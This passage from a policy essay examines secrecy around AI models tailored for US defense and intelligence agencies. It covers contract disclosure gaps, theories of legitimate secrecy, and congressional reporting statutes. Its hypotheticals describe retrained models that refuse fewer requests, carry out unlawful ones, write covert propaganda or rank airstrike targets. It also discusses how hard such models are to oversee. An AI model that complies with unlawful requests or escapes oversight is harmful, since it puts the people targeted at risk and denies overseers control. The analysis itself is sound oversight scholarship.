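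The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that more than $40 billion in other transaction agreements was missing from the site. A press release on Capitol Releases cites a later GAO figure of $77.5 billion for the Defense Department alone between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. In 2026, GAO still found that agencies reported these agreements inconsistently.

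Officials use these agreements because they are faster than ordinary contracts and attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. Most of the missing money has nothing to do with secret AI, and over $10 billion of GAO's first total appeared to be for COVID-19. But the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many led directly to production awards. So an AI prototype could become a routine tool without anyone being able to trace the change through the spending records.

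Some agreements appeared in another government database, the Federal Procurement Data System, including a deal between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that the $3.5 million deal was the company's largest public payout from the federal government. The government had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's better-known $200 million award. HigherGov, a site that republishes procurement data, lists the Cyber Command deal's dates, its location in Columbia, Maryland, and the description "AI platform training." These details don't show whether OpenAI was teaching officers to use a chatbot or training a model.

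Even these records have become harder to reach. In late February 2026, the database's main website began redirecting visitors to another site that requires an account. According to Poulson, in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, two government representatives confirmed that the shutdown of anonymous access was deliberate. The records are also not entirely reliable. A security researcher planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in the official databases to expose a weakness, and Poulson found them still there after the researcher had reported the problem.

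Congress has started to close the gap with the Stop Secret Spending Act, which adds other transaction agreements to the public reporting requirements. The president signed it on September 11, 2026, according to *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. Agencies have three years to comply, according to *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*, QuorumCivic's summary of the bill. An annual report must also cover the spending that remains undisclosed and give the reasons, such as classification.

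The annual report may turn out to be more useful than the listings. A new entry as brief as "AI platform training" would reveal that a deal exists but almost nothing about the model or its rules. A statement of how much an agency has withheld, and why, at least shows Congress where to look. Pozen recommends this kind of disclosure, in which the government admits that it is keeping a secret without revealing it. In *What is deep secrecy* (2010), however, the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, found it troubling that Pozen would still leave so much between full exposure and complete concealment.

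### Military secrets and business secrets

The government gave two reasons for its redactions, military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. Military secrecy is supposed to protect the whole country, for example by keeping an enemy from learning how to fool a targeting system, while commercial confidentiality protects a company from its competitors. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for each, and the commercial one is fairly easy to satisfy. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information generally qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

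Companies have a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, and their wish to protect prices and technical methods deserves considerable deference. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company that expected the Pentagon to publish it might refuse to sell. Commercial secrecy can also serve national security, because a foreign military could copy the same method.

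The rules for using the model are different because they define what the state may do with a powerful tool. A company's wish to keep its terms from a competitor is a poor reason to hide them from the people the state governs. OpenAI's conduct suggests that publishing them is not very dangerous. It posted clauses from its agreement, and within days Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported new wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The earlier text had mentioned only "private information," which Axios noted would have left a gap for data such as people's locations and web browsing. Outside critics could not have pointed to the gap if the original clause had stayed secret.

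A published rule can still be changed in secret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the company's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The government could redact that modification as thoroughly as it redacted "System Oversight."

Officials sometimes withhold information without citing either reason. After the 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had checked that the four companies' models were safe. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Shanahan thought this was a missed opportunity. He said that when he ran the Pentagon's AI center, he would discuss testing in public without revealing anything sensitive, because he believed he owed it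 to people.

Commercial confidentiality is weakest as a reason to keep information from overseers, because a senator with a clearance does not compete with AI companies and can read a contract without publishing it. The Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

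## When secrecy can be legitimate in a democracy

A senator with a clearance can read a secret contract on behalf of people who can't. Defenders of state secrecy rely heavily on this arrangement, which they think can give a government the right to keep secrets and not merely the legal power to do so.

### Legitimacy, legality and approval

Neither legality nor public approval gives a government the right to act. Suppose a country's constitution lets parliament take the vote away from a minority, and parliament does so with most voters' support. The minority has no reason to accept this as a rightful use of power. Conversely, a tax that a fairly elected parliament passes by the usual procedure can be legitimate even if most people hate it.

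Legality and public approval are especially poor guides to whether a secret program is legitimate. Government lawyers often decide in private what the law allows, so an "any lawful use" clause may in practice permit whatever those lawyers approve. People who tell pollsters that the Pentagon should use AI are not giving an opinion on a retrained model they haven't been told about.

Philosophers often say that political authority is "content-independent," meaning that a rule binds people because of who made it and how, whether or not it is a good rule. A driver who is sure that the speed limit should be higher still has to obey it. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska extends this idea to secrets. She argues that if a policy's authority doesn't depend on what citizens think of its details, it doesn't depend on their knowing the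 details either. In her view, citizens need to know and authorize only the rules under which officials make policy.

This argument is a little hasty, because the driver can campaign to raise the speed limit, but nobody can campaign against a policy they have never heard of. But Mokrosinska accepts that officials have authority only within limits that citizens set, such as respect for equality and privacy, and only if somebody can verify that they stay within those limits. Her defense of secrecy therefore depends on finding somebody who can verify this.

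### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general policy behind it, is "incompatible with publicity." If officials have to hide a policy because everyone would oppose it, Kant took this as a sign that the policy is unjust.

Officials don't have to publish anything to pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant was asking how an ideal, rational public would respond to a policy, not to each act under it. If police announce a raid on the local mafia, the suspects will leave before it happens, but police can openly defend a policy of raiding criminals without warning. An intelligence agency could likewise defend using models that don't refuse to translate stolen military documents, without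 revealing which documents it has stolen, but it could hardly defend using the same models to read the political opposition's mail.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is just. A ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because no one can stop him. A policy can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to justice. If an agency published a list of the documents its model misreads, foreign armies would start writing documents that way and the model would become useless. The philosopher David Luban suggests a revision, which the encyclopedia accepts, that a policy's failure in public should count against it only if whatever makes it fail has some moral justification, as people's resistance to having their mail read does.

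Deciding how to describe the policy is harder. Almost any audience would accept "We adapt AI models for intelligence work", but that description covers programs that nobody would accept if they heard the details. A description that includes the date of the raid fails the test every time. Kant didn't say how general a maxim should be, so an official who wants a policy to pass can usually find wording that works.

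Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. In 1874 he argued that an act that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret, provided secrecy has better effects on general happiness. He added that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. A government that followed him would hide both its classified models and its policy of hiding them.

American practice is more open than that, at least formally. When an agency "neither confirms nor denies" that a document exists, the public knows that agencies give such answers and can debate when they should. The encyclopedia suggests that this practice could pass Kant's test if the permitted reasons are open to debate and someone checks how agencies apply them.

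### Deciding in public what to keep secret

An official can apply Kant's test alone, and most officials will probably find that they pass. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accepted that a policy may be secret, but only if real citizens have openly debated whether the secrecy is necessary and what form it should take. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy" in a 1999 article, "Democratic Secrecy," quoted in Mokrosinska's *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022).

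Tax audits work roughly this way. People know that the tax office picks some returns to audit and hides its selection formula so that cheats can't work around it. Voters can debate whether the office should have this power without seeing the formula.

Congress could hold the same kind of debate about tailored models. It could consider whether an intelligence agency should have a model that refuses less often than the public one and, if so, for which kinds of request and who should test it. Members could settle these questions without revealing any prompts. A press release announcing that such models exist does not replace that debate, because it gives people nothing to decide. The dispute over Anthropic's contract in early 2026 made some of these questions public, but mostly as a matter between a supplier and its customer.

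Thompson acknowledged that the facts a government can reveal may be too few for citizens to give valid authorization. People who approve of models that help with "military operations" may be thinking of supply convoys. Someone has to check whether the particular cases are the sort of thing citizens had in mind.

### The argument from oversight

Public rules plus private checking make up the usual defense of classified programs, which runs roughly as follows:

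1. Some of the state's proper tasks fail if it discloses how it carries them out.
2. Citizens can authorize secrecy for those tasks in general terms.
3. Elected overseers can check particular cases on the citizens' behalf.
4. The overseers are informed, independent of the people they oversee, competent to judge, and able to act on what they find.
5. Therefore the secrecy is legitimate.

Most of this argument is a general theory of government that someone could accept or reject without knowing anything about AI. But the claim about what the overseers are like concerns particular people and a particular program. Even in the same year, it could be true of a committee when it oversees spy satellites but not when it oversees language models.

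The conclusion applies only to a program's secrecy, not to the program itself. Overseers who meet every condition can still approve something terrible, such as a program that tortures prisoners, and it would still be wrong even if they knew all about it.

### What overseers need

The four conditions come from how citizens check their government when nothing is secret. Suppose a city changes a bus route. A resident can read the timetable, has no job that depends on defending the change, can tell when the bus is late, and can vote against the mayor. If any one of these is missing, the resident can do little to check the mayor. Overseers of a secret program stand in for that resident, so they need the same four things.

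To be informed, legislators must learn what they would need to know to object, while objecting could still make a difference. Agencies are tempted to share only what supports the policies they prefer. An agency could truthfully tell a committee that its model now refuses far fewer requests, but leave out that the model, like one of the versions in the earlier example, carries out every unlawful request.

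A committee's independence depends partly on who sits on it. The security researcher Marina Caparini has pointed out that in parliamentary systems, ministers come from the majority party, whose members are often unwilling to criticize them. Germany deals with this by rotating the chair of its oversight committee between majority and opposition. American presidents don't sit in Congress, but many of the people overseeing them belong to their party. An overseer of AI models should also be independent of the companies that build them.

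Competent overseers understand the information they receive. A committee might receive complete logs of a model's answers and learn nothing from them, because no one on its staff knows what an ordinary refusal looks like or how to test for an unusual one. Adding experts helps, but it also increases the number of people who might leak. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser recommends a group large enough to understand and influence a program, but small enough to limit the risk of leaks.

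Finally, overseers must be able to act, for instance by issuing subpoenas, cutting off money or forcing officials to change the program. In *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, the law professor Posner describes members of Congress who knew of controversial secret programs but could do little more than object to the executive, which was free to ignore them. Telling the public would probably have been illegal.

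Strength in one condition doesn't make up for the absence of another. Even a very capable committee can't provide oversight if it isn't briefed or has no power to act on what it learns. The conditions can also work against each other. If a committee cuts an agency's budget, the agency may tell it less at the next briefing. Kitrosser proposes raising a committee's standing and powers, so that its members gain more by demanding information and the executive loses more by refusing it.

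### Is necessity enough?

Hardly anyone disputes that some tasks fail if the state discloses them. Some defenders of executive secrecy think this is nearly enough to justify it, and that oversight is a useful extra at best. Gabriel Schoenfeld, for example, calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance." He argues that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was legitimate because American democracy needed it to survive. The public knew nothing about the project, and many of its workers didn't know what they were making. Posner and his fellow legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should not second-guess the executive in an emergency, because deciding what counts as an emergency takes political judgment that judges lack.

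Mokrosinska replies that necessity cannot give a government authority, borrowing an argument from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. Suppose a law lists the emergencies in which the government may suspend the usual rules. When an emergency arises that isn't on the list, the government can say the situation is so urgent that it must suspend the list too. Anyone who accepted necessity as a reason to suspend the usual rules has no good answer to this, so the limits hold only as long as officials are willing to follow them.

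Her British example shows how this can happen without anyone behaving outrageously. Ministers used a power meant for exceptional circumstances to veto the release of cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq. The information commissioner warned that ministers would always call the most significant minutes exceptional.

Mokrosinska accepts that a secret of this kind may still be "vindicated," a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen, meaning that people look back and are glad, on balance, that officials kept it, although the officials had no authority to do so at the time. For her, that is the most anyone can say for the Manhattan Project.

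Her objection is strongest in real emergencies, but most secrecy is routine. Legislators can write a good rule about hiding the positions of submarines years before anyone needs it. Tailored models are closer to that case than to an emergency. The Pentagon signed its agreements in 2025 and has amended them repeatedly since, which leaves ample time for a public debate about which changes to permit, so officials who skipped that debate couldn't say that events had forced them to.

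### Secret law

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, denies that citizens can authorize what the state hides from them. If he doesn't know what the state is doing, he writes, he can't understand himself "either as in harmony or in dissonance with my polity." He can neither consent nor object, and so secret law undermines the government's right to rule. Kutz also argues, more practically, that laws are supposed to coordinate what people do, and people can't follow a rule they have never seen.

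Secret law is not rare. Manes finds secret rules and legal interpretations behind NSA surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. Congress writes some of this material itself, in classified addenda to its reports on legislation, which puts legislators in an awkward position when they try to protect the public from secret rules. *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2015) found that references to these addenda in public statutes had risen sharply in recent years.

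*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* answers Kutz's practical point by arguing that a rule has to be known only to the people it is meant to guide. Instructions to foreign intelligence officers have to reach those officers, but they can work if no one else reads them. A restriction on public access, however, can't guide anyone's behavior and has no authority if the public doesn't know that there is something it may not see. Mokrosinska therefore defends only shallow secrets, those whose existence the public knows about.

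This seems right for an operating manual but less convincing for a rule about when a model may sort through Americans' messages. Officials are the ones who follow that rule, but a citizen who knew about it might write different messages, hire a lawyer or vote for someone else. The rule determines what the state may do to her, so it belongs among the limits that citizens are supposed to set. Kutz's objection is strong against secret rules of this kind and much weaker against secret operations.

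Tailored models raise a problem that neither side considered. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that laws can be secret, but only if somebody knows what they contain. When a developer retrains a model to refuse fewer requests, the rule that determines what it will and won't do may exist only in its weights, so a committee might approve a rule that nobody has written down.

### Who checks the overseers?

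Secret oversight may only shift the problem of trust from the executive to its overseers. The political theorist Sagar (2013) argues in *Secrets and Leaks* that lawmakers and judges lack the information they would need to oversee the executive. If a few members of Congress did have access to everything, the public would have to trust them instead, because their own conduct would be "shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). One committee might spend a month testing a model and another might spend an afternoon chatting with its managers, and the public could not tell the difference.

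A court or an expert panel wouldn't solve this. In a 2013 blog post about the book, Sagar considers letting such a body decide what the president must share with Congress. It would need to understand current policy well enough to tell whether the president is covering something up or keeping a delicate negotiation from a "loudmouth" on the committee. It would also have to weigh harms that nobody can measure objectively, so its members' values would decide the outcome. Political parties would therefore try to capture it, and because it would work in secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a party had succeeded.

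Sagar thinks that presidents may reasonably withhold some information from Congress. He largely defends the existing system, in which officials try to stop leaks and the press keeps publishing some of them. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review for the CIA's journal, Manosevitz summarizes Sagar's view as being that Congress does well at investigating abuses that leaks have already revealed.

Leaks are a weaker check on classified AI models than on most classified programs, because a leak depends on an employee who knows that something is wrong, and the people using a retrained model may not know this.

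Overseers can still be useful despite Sagar's regress. An abuse is harder to hide if both the agency's director and the leader of the opposition have to keep quiet about it, because they rarely want the same things. This is why Mokrosinska favors committees with opposition members. She also likes Kitrosser's proposal for staged oversight, in which a small group hears the secret first and can vote to share it with a larger one. Members of the small group then know that colleagues may later see what they let through. Declassification after some decades lets the public judge the overseers too, though by then it may be too late to correct much.

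Posner draws a further possibility from Sagar's book, which Posner calls "meta-oversight." Even when voters don't know about a particular abuse, they can punish a president who claims more secrecy than seems reasonable. Posner, a defender of strong executive power, doesn't expect this check to be very precise. He thinks the public can judge only by very broad signs, such as whether the country has suffered an attack or whether neighbors are disappearing at night, and that security requires accepting some risk of abuse. A classified model that wrongly put a few thousand people on a watch list would produce neither of these signs.

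### People whom no committee represents

American intelligence agencies do much of their work on foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reports that the government targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 people in 2024 under Section 702, a surveillance law that covers foreigners overseas. The law requires no court order for each person, although a secret court periodically reviews the ground rules. If a tailored model helped to choose the targets, a congressional committee could check it on behalf of Americans, but it is hard to see how the committee could give permission on behalf of the foreigners being targeted.

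Kant's test covers the shopkeeper because it concerns actions that affect the rights of any human being. One of his examples is a large state that plans to take over a small neighbor and can't admit the plan, since the other small states would unite against it. John Stuart Mill thought voters should regard themselves as accountable to people who had no vote, such as the women of his day. He was writing about people in the same country, but his reason, that voters' choices affected them, also applies to people abroad.

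A defender of the argument from oversight can rightly point out that foreigners don't consent to American tariffs either, and that they have their own governments to protect them. But those governments can protest a tariff because they can read it, and secrecy takes away much of the protection they can offer.

A committee's approval also can't remove the limits on what a state may do to people. Poland hosted secret CIA prisons in the early 2000s, and Mokrosinska finds its involvement illegitimate partly because it was a deep secret and partly because the secrecy concealed violations of the prisoners' human rights. The second reason would still apply even if a Polish committee had known everything.

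Legislative oversight can at best justify keeping a model secret from the citizens who elected the legislators. The state owes more than oversight to the foreigners on whom it uses the model. At a minimum, it should follow rules that respect their rights, and it should publish those rules so that their governments can object.

### AI inside secret agencies

So far the difficulty has been getting information out of an agency, but with AI the agency may not have the information. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's *'The Double Black Box'*. Her 2025 book is named after two boxes, which she discusses in the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The outer box is the familiar secrecy around national security, and inside it is an AI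 system whose workings are opaque.

Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's program on liberty and national security, writes in her review of the book that this means an agency's lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. She adds that members of Congress may not know whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, or what caused an AI-powered weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that they will be eager to investigate, since both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

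Ignorance of how a model will behave is a worse problem for oversight than ordinary concealment. An honest engineer could tell a senator what a spy satellite can photograph, but if she asks how a tailored model will respond to a cleverly worded unlawful request, she may not find out even if everyone in the room answers honestly, because none of them knows.

Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk AI systems in national security and require reports to Congress like those for covert action. It would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control and set up a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel thinks reporting would be an improvement but doubts the covert-action rules suit AI. Those rules were designed for separate events, such as an operation with a start date, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. She also asks whether members and their staffs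 could evaluate the reports.

Deeks wants "radical transparency" from the executive too, and cites the Defense Department's public directive on autonomous weapons as an example. The directive calls for commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but as Patel notes, it doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who decides. An agency could formally satisfy Gutmann and Thompson with a sentence like that while telling citizens very little about what they were authorizing.

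In one respect, though, a model is easier to oversee than a person. If a committee's engineers had access to the government version, they could give it the same 10,000 requests every month and compare the answers, which they couldn't do with a spy. They might miss rare behavior, but they would learn more than they could from a briefing. Deeks's objection shows that overseers can't become informed and competent about AI by listening to officials, which is most of what happens in a closed briefing, but it doesn't show that they can never become so.

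### Two states with the same model

Two imaginary countries, North and South, run identical copies of a secret model to sort intercepted messages. Citizens of both know that such a model exists and what general rules govern its use. For ten years, the two copies give the same answers and help catch the same number of spies, and their use wrongs nobody. North has an elected committee that knows how the developer altered the model, employs engineers to test it, and can shut it down. In South, nobody outside the agency that uses the model may examine it. Is the secrecy any more legitimate in North?

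Someone who cares only about results will say no, since the results are the same, but only the person telling the story knows that. South's citizens have only the agency's word, and even a spotless record would prove little. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone in South's agency abuses the model. South would still have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without an abuse. If North's committee cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, North's chance would be about 90 percent, so a decade without abuse is more likely than not in either country.

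One difference, then, is that if the agency's director had asked for a list of opposition politicians' messages, North's committee could have found out and stopped it. The duty to explain themselves may also keep officials from making some requests. Deeks's earlier article *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) notes that officials who must give public reasons can make better decisions and commit fewer abuses. A closed committee probably has a similar but weaker effect, provided that it asks questions.

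Risk can't be the whole difference between North and South. Suppose South's director would never misuse the model. The risk in South is then zero, lower than in North, but her citizens are safe because of her character, which they didn't choose and can't inspect. If she changed her mind about what the model should do, no one they elected would have a say. In North, people who answer to voters control the limits. In Mokrosinska's terms, South's program could at most be vindicated later, when its citizens learn the facts and don't regret it, whereas North's officials have authority while they are acting.

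The difference between the two countries shrinks if North's committee is less effective. If its members never open the file, or are allowed to read the test results but can't act on them, the director is in charge in both countries, even though North has a committee.

Sagar would point out that North's citizens can't see which kind of committee they have, so the two countries look much the same to the public. North can give its citizens some evidence without exposing the model by publishing the committee's legal powers, the number of engineers on its staff, how often they tested the model, and whether the committee has ever made the agency change the model.

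## What intelligence committees must be told, and whether that covers AI models

Americans, like North's citizens, can look up their overseers' legal powers, because public statutes set out what the executive must tell the Senate and House intelligence committees. Congress wrote the main reporting duties with spies and secret operations abroad in mind. How well these duties cover a retrained AI model depends mostly on what officials use the model for and who decides whether a change to it is worth reporting.

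### Keeping the committees "fully and currently informed"

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity." The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action taken or planned.

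Under the same statute, the committees have a right to hear about an activity, but an agency doesn't need their approval to begin it. If the CIA told the committees in January that its analysts would switch to a tailored model in March, and every member objected, the agency could still lawfully make the switch.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, and on the head of each agency. They must report significant planned activities and significant failures in writing. Agencies must also give either committee any information or material it requests about an intelligence activity, including the activity's legal basis.

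For AI models, the right to request material may be more useful than the notices. A committee that knew what to ask for could demand the model's standing instructions, its test results, the logs, and the lawyers' memo on what counts as lawful use. But an agency must provide only what is in its "custody or control," and the examples used to train a model to refuse less may never have left the developer's computers.

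Agency heads must tell the committees all this only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters." But the general provisions bar officials from withholding information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The most natural reading is that officials may take care in how they tell the committees something, but can't withhold it just because it is secret. They sometimes brief only the two committees' chairs and the senior members from the other party, known as the Gang of Four. No statute provides for this, but members have reportedly accepted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

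The statutes don't define "significant." *Congressional Notification*, a 2017 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, provides the working definition. Its examples include activities that risk loss of life, new collection techniques that depart from earlier practice, and some large purchases. The head of each agency decides whether something is reportable, and normally has 14 days after that decision to send a written notice. In unclear cases, agencies should lean toward sending one.

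The directive also requires an agency's general counsel to notify the committees of any significant interpretation of the law within 30 days after the agency starts acting on it. This could be the most important notice for a model sold under an "any lawful use" clause, which in practice permits whatever the agency's lawyers approve. However, the general counsel also decides which interpretations are significant.

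### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The rules are stricter for covert action, meaning attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The President can authorize it only through a finding, a formal determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, although in an emergency the President has 48 hours to write it. It can't authorize an action that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

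A finding must list every government agency that will play a significant part. It must also disclose whether outside parties will take part, but government contractors apparently don't count as outsiders. A finding for a propaganda campaign might therefore omit the AI company that supplied the model used to write the propaganda.

The President normally reports the finding to both committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the President may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member from each party on both intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service explains that the President must give reasons for this restriction. After 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all committee members or explain why access must stay limited.

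### Programs with restricted access

Controlled access programs are the intelligence agencies' version of the Pentagon's special access programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency head must notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders before the agency creates one, opens a new compartment inside one, or spends any money on either. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the same people on every controlled access program at least twice a year.

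Congress may hear more reliably about a tailored model kept in one of these compartments than about one that thousands of analysts use on an ordinary secret network. An agency must notify Congress before opening a compartment for a model, and no one can waive the notice by deciding that the matter isn't significant enough. The agency must also give notice before moving a "capability" out of the program, for example into a Pentagon special access program, unless it is responding to an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization.

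The Pentagon reports its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, rather than to the intelligence committees. By law it must notify them and then wait 30 days before starting a program. For waived programs, only the chairs and senior minority members of those committees hear the details.

This division can leave each committee with incomplete information. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee complained of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "that impede oversight." It was writing about space programs, but the same separation could keep two committees from realizing that they oversee the same model.

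### What the committees can do with what they learn

The committees do much of their work in closed hearings, where members and cleared staff question officials. The committees can also put instructions in the classified annex to the annual intelligence bill. The annex contains a legally binding schedule of how much money each secret activity may receive. The public can't read the annex, but any senator may, subject to the committee's rules. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence budget.

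Through the annex, Congress could forbid an agency to spend money on a particular model, or withhold part of the agency's budget until the agency lets the committee's engineers test the model. Withholding money works best when an agency wants something expensive. The Pentagon had committed very little money under OpenAI's 2025 award, so to change how an agency uses such a model, a committee might have to threaten something the agency values more.

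Both committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. Subpoenas work slowly against executive officials, because the President can claim executive privilege and the Justice Department rarely prosecutes officials who rely on that claim. An AI company can't claim the privilege. If a developer refused to hand over its training records, the Senate could ask a court to order it to, and a confidentiality clause in the developer's contract would be a weak excuse. Because private companies hold so much of the evidence about tailored models, subpoenas are more useful for investigating those models than for investigating spies.

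The Senate committee can try to publish a secret against the President's wishes. Suppose it learns that an agency has used a model to sort Americans by their politics, and most of the committee's members want the public to know. Under the 1976 resolution that created the committee, it votes to disclose the information and the party leaders inform the President. If the President doesn't object within five days, the committee can publish. If the President objects personally and in writing, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes.

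A senator who loses that vote has few good options. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor, but the Senate can punish or even expel a member who reveals a secret without permission.

### One model in three places

Suppose a developer retrains a model for the government so that it refuses 5 percent of requests instead of 30 percent, and three groups run the same weights. CIA analysts use the model to summarize intercepted messages. Another CIA office uses it to write hundreds of online comments a day under invented names, to turn voters in a foreign country against a Chinese naval base. A combatant command uses it to rank targets for airstrikes.

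The analysts are clearly engaged in an intelligence activity, so the committees have a right to be kept informed about it. It is less clear whether anyone must notify them in writing about the model. The 2017 directive lists new collection techniques, but summarizing messages that an agency already has isn't collection. The agency head could decide that a better summarizing tool is routine and mention it only in a general briefing on technology. If a bad summary later caused major errors that affected national security policy, the agency would have to report a significant intelligence failure, but only after the harm had occurred.

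The online comments are covert action, so the President needs a finding. The committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, should hear about the campaign before it starts. They would learn its purpose and which agencies are involved, but they might not learn that a model writes the comments, let alone that the public version would have refused to.

The command's airstrikes are "traditional military activities," which the law exempts from the covert action rules. The defense committees oversee these activities, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon doesn't typically notify Congress of them in advance. When the military carries out a lethal operation against a particular person, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours. The committees would learn about the strike, but not necessarily about the software that put the person on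 the target list.

| Use of the model | Who must hear about it | When | Subject of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intercepted messages | Intelligence committees | In advance, if the agency head considers it significant | The activity and why it matters |
| Writing covert propaganda | Intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | The President's finding |
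| Ranking targets for airstrikes | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours after a strike on a particular person | The strike |

Officials have some freedom to choose which set of rules applies. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon was labeling secret intelligence gathering as preparation for the battlefield, even when it had only "the slightest nexus" to a distant future operation. As a result, the intelligence committees often did not examine it. The same could happen if a military command used the model to read the messages of an army it might fight one day.

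### When only the model changes

A year later the developer updates the model, which now refuses 1 percent of requests and carries out some unlawful ones. The analysts still use it to summarize messages, the propaganda office to write comments, and the command to rank targets. Does anyone have to tell Congress about the update?

The President must report significant changes to a covert action itself, including new risks to life. An update that led the model to incite riots might qualify, but one that only improved the grammar of its comments would not. An update to the model would not change the duty to report each of the airstrikes.

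The reporting requirement most likely to cover these models is in the 2017 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Besides the activities that the statute covers, it tells agencies to report "substantial changes in the capabilities or known vulnerabilities" of intelligence systems. A model that now does what it used to refuse has arguably gained a capability, though an agency lawyer could answer that it always had the ability and the developer only removed an obstacle. The directive also covers activities likely to have significant effects on Americans' privacy or civil liberties. An agency would find it harder to argue that this provision doesn't apply if the newly permitted requests included reading Americans' mail.

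Even on the generous reading, this rule is weak because it is the executive's own policy, which a later director can rewrite, and it doesn't bind a military command that isn't part of an intelligence agency. It also depends on an agency head who may not know that the update changed anything. The directive also lists the major modification or termination of a significant contract, so an intelligence agency would probably have to notify the committees if it dropped a large AI supplier, but might not if it let its new supplier retrain the model.

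Congress already requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every quarter on cyber capabilities that the military develops as weapons, as well as on attacks that use them. A model tailored to break into enemy networks might fall under this rule, but no similar rule covers a model tailored to write, translate or pick targets.

The committees' experience suggests that a longer list of what must be reported is needed, even if "fully and currently informed" is broad enough to include any change that a reasonable overseer would want to know about. Two complaints, neither about AI, suggest that officials often leave out what no rule specifically requires them to report. In the additional views to the August 2026 report, five Republican senators complained that President Biden's intelligence director had not notified Congress of adjustments to intelligence support for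 Israel. Congress had given the director broad authority over such sharing in 2004, expecting transparency in return. The senators' remedy was to write a specific duty into the new bill. The committee as a whole complained that it had "historically not received timely notice" when agency heads declassified information, and the bill makes that notice a specific duty as well.

### Six senators write to the companies

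On March 25, 2026, less than a month after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators sent letters with the same nine questions to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Alphabet, Microsoft AI and Meta. The senators asked for answers by April 3 (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

The senators asked which models each company had supplied to the Defense Department, and at what classification levels. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans, and requested the results. These questions address the models themselves more directly than any of the statutory notices do.

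The senators also asked whether cleared engineers working inside the military had a way to alert their company's uncleared leaders to potential misuse, and requested supporting documents. Telling an uncleared boss about a secret operation may be a crime. A company could work around this by getting a clearance for a senior lawyer, or by agreeing with the Pentagon on a warning that reveals nothing secret, such as "a use has breached section 4." The chief executive could then demand a meeting or suspend the service without knowing what had happened.

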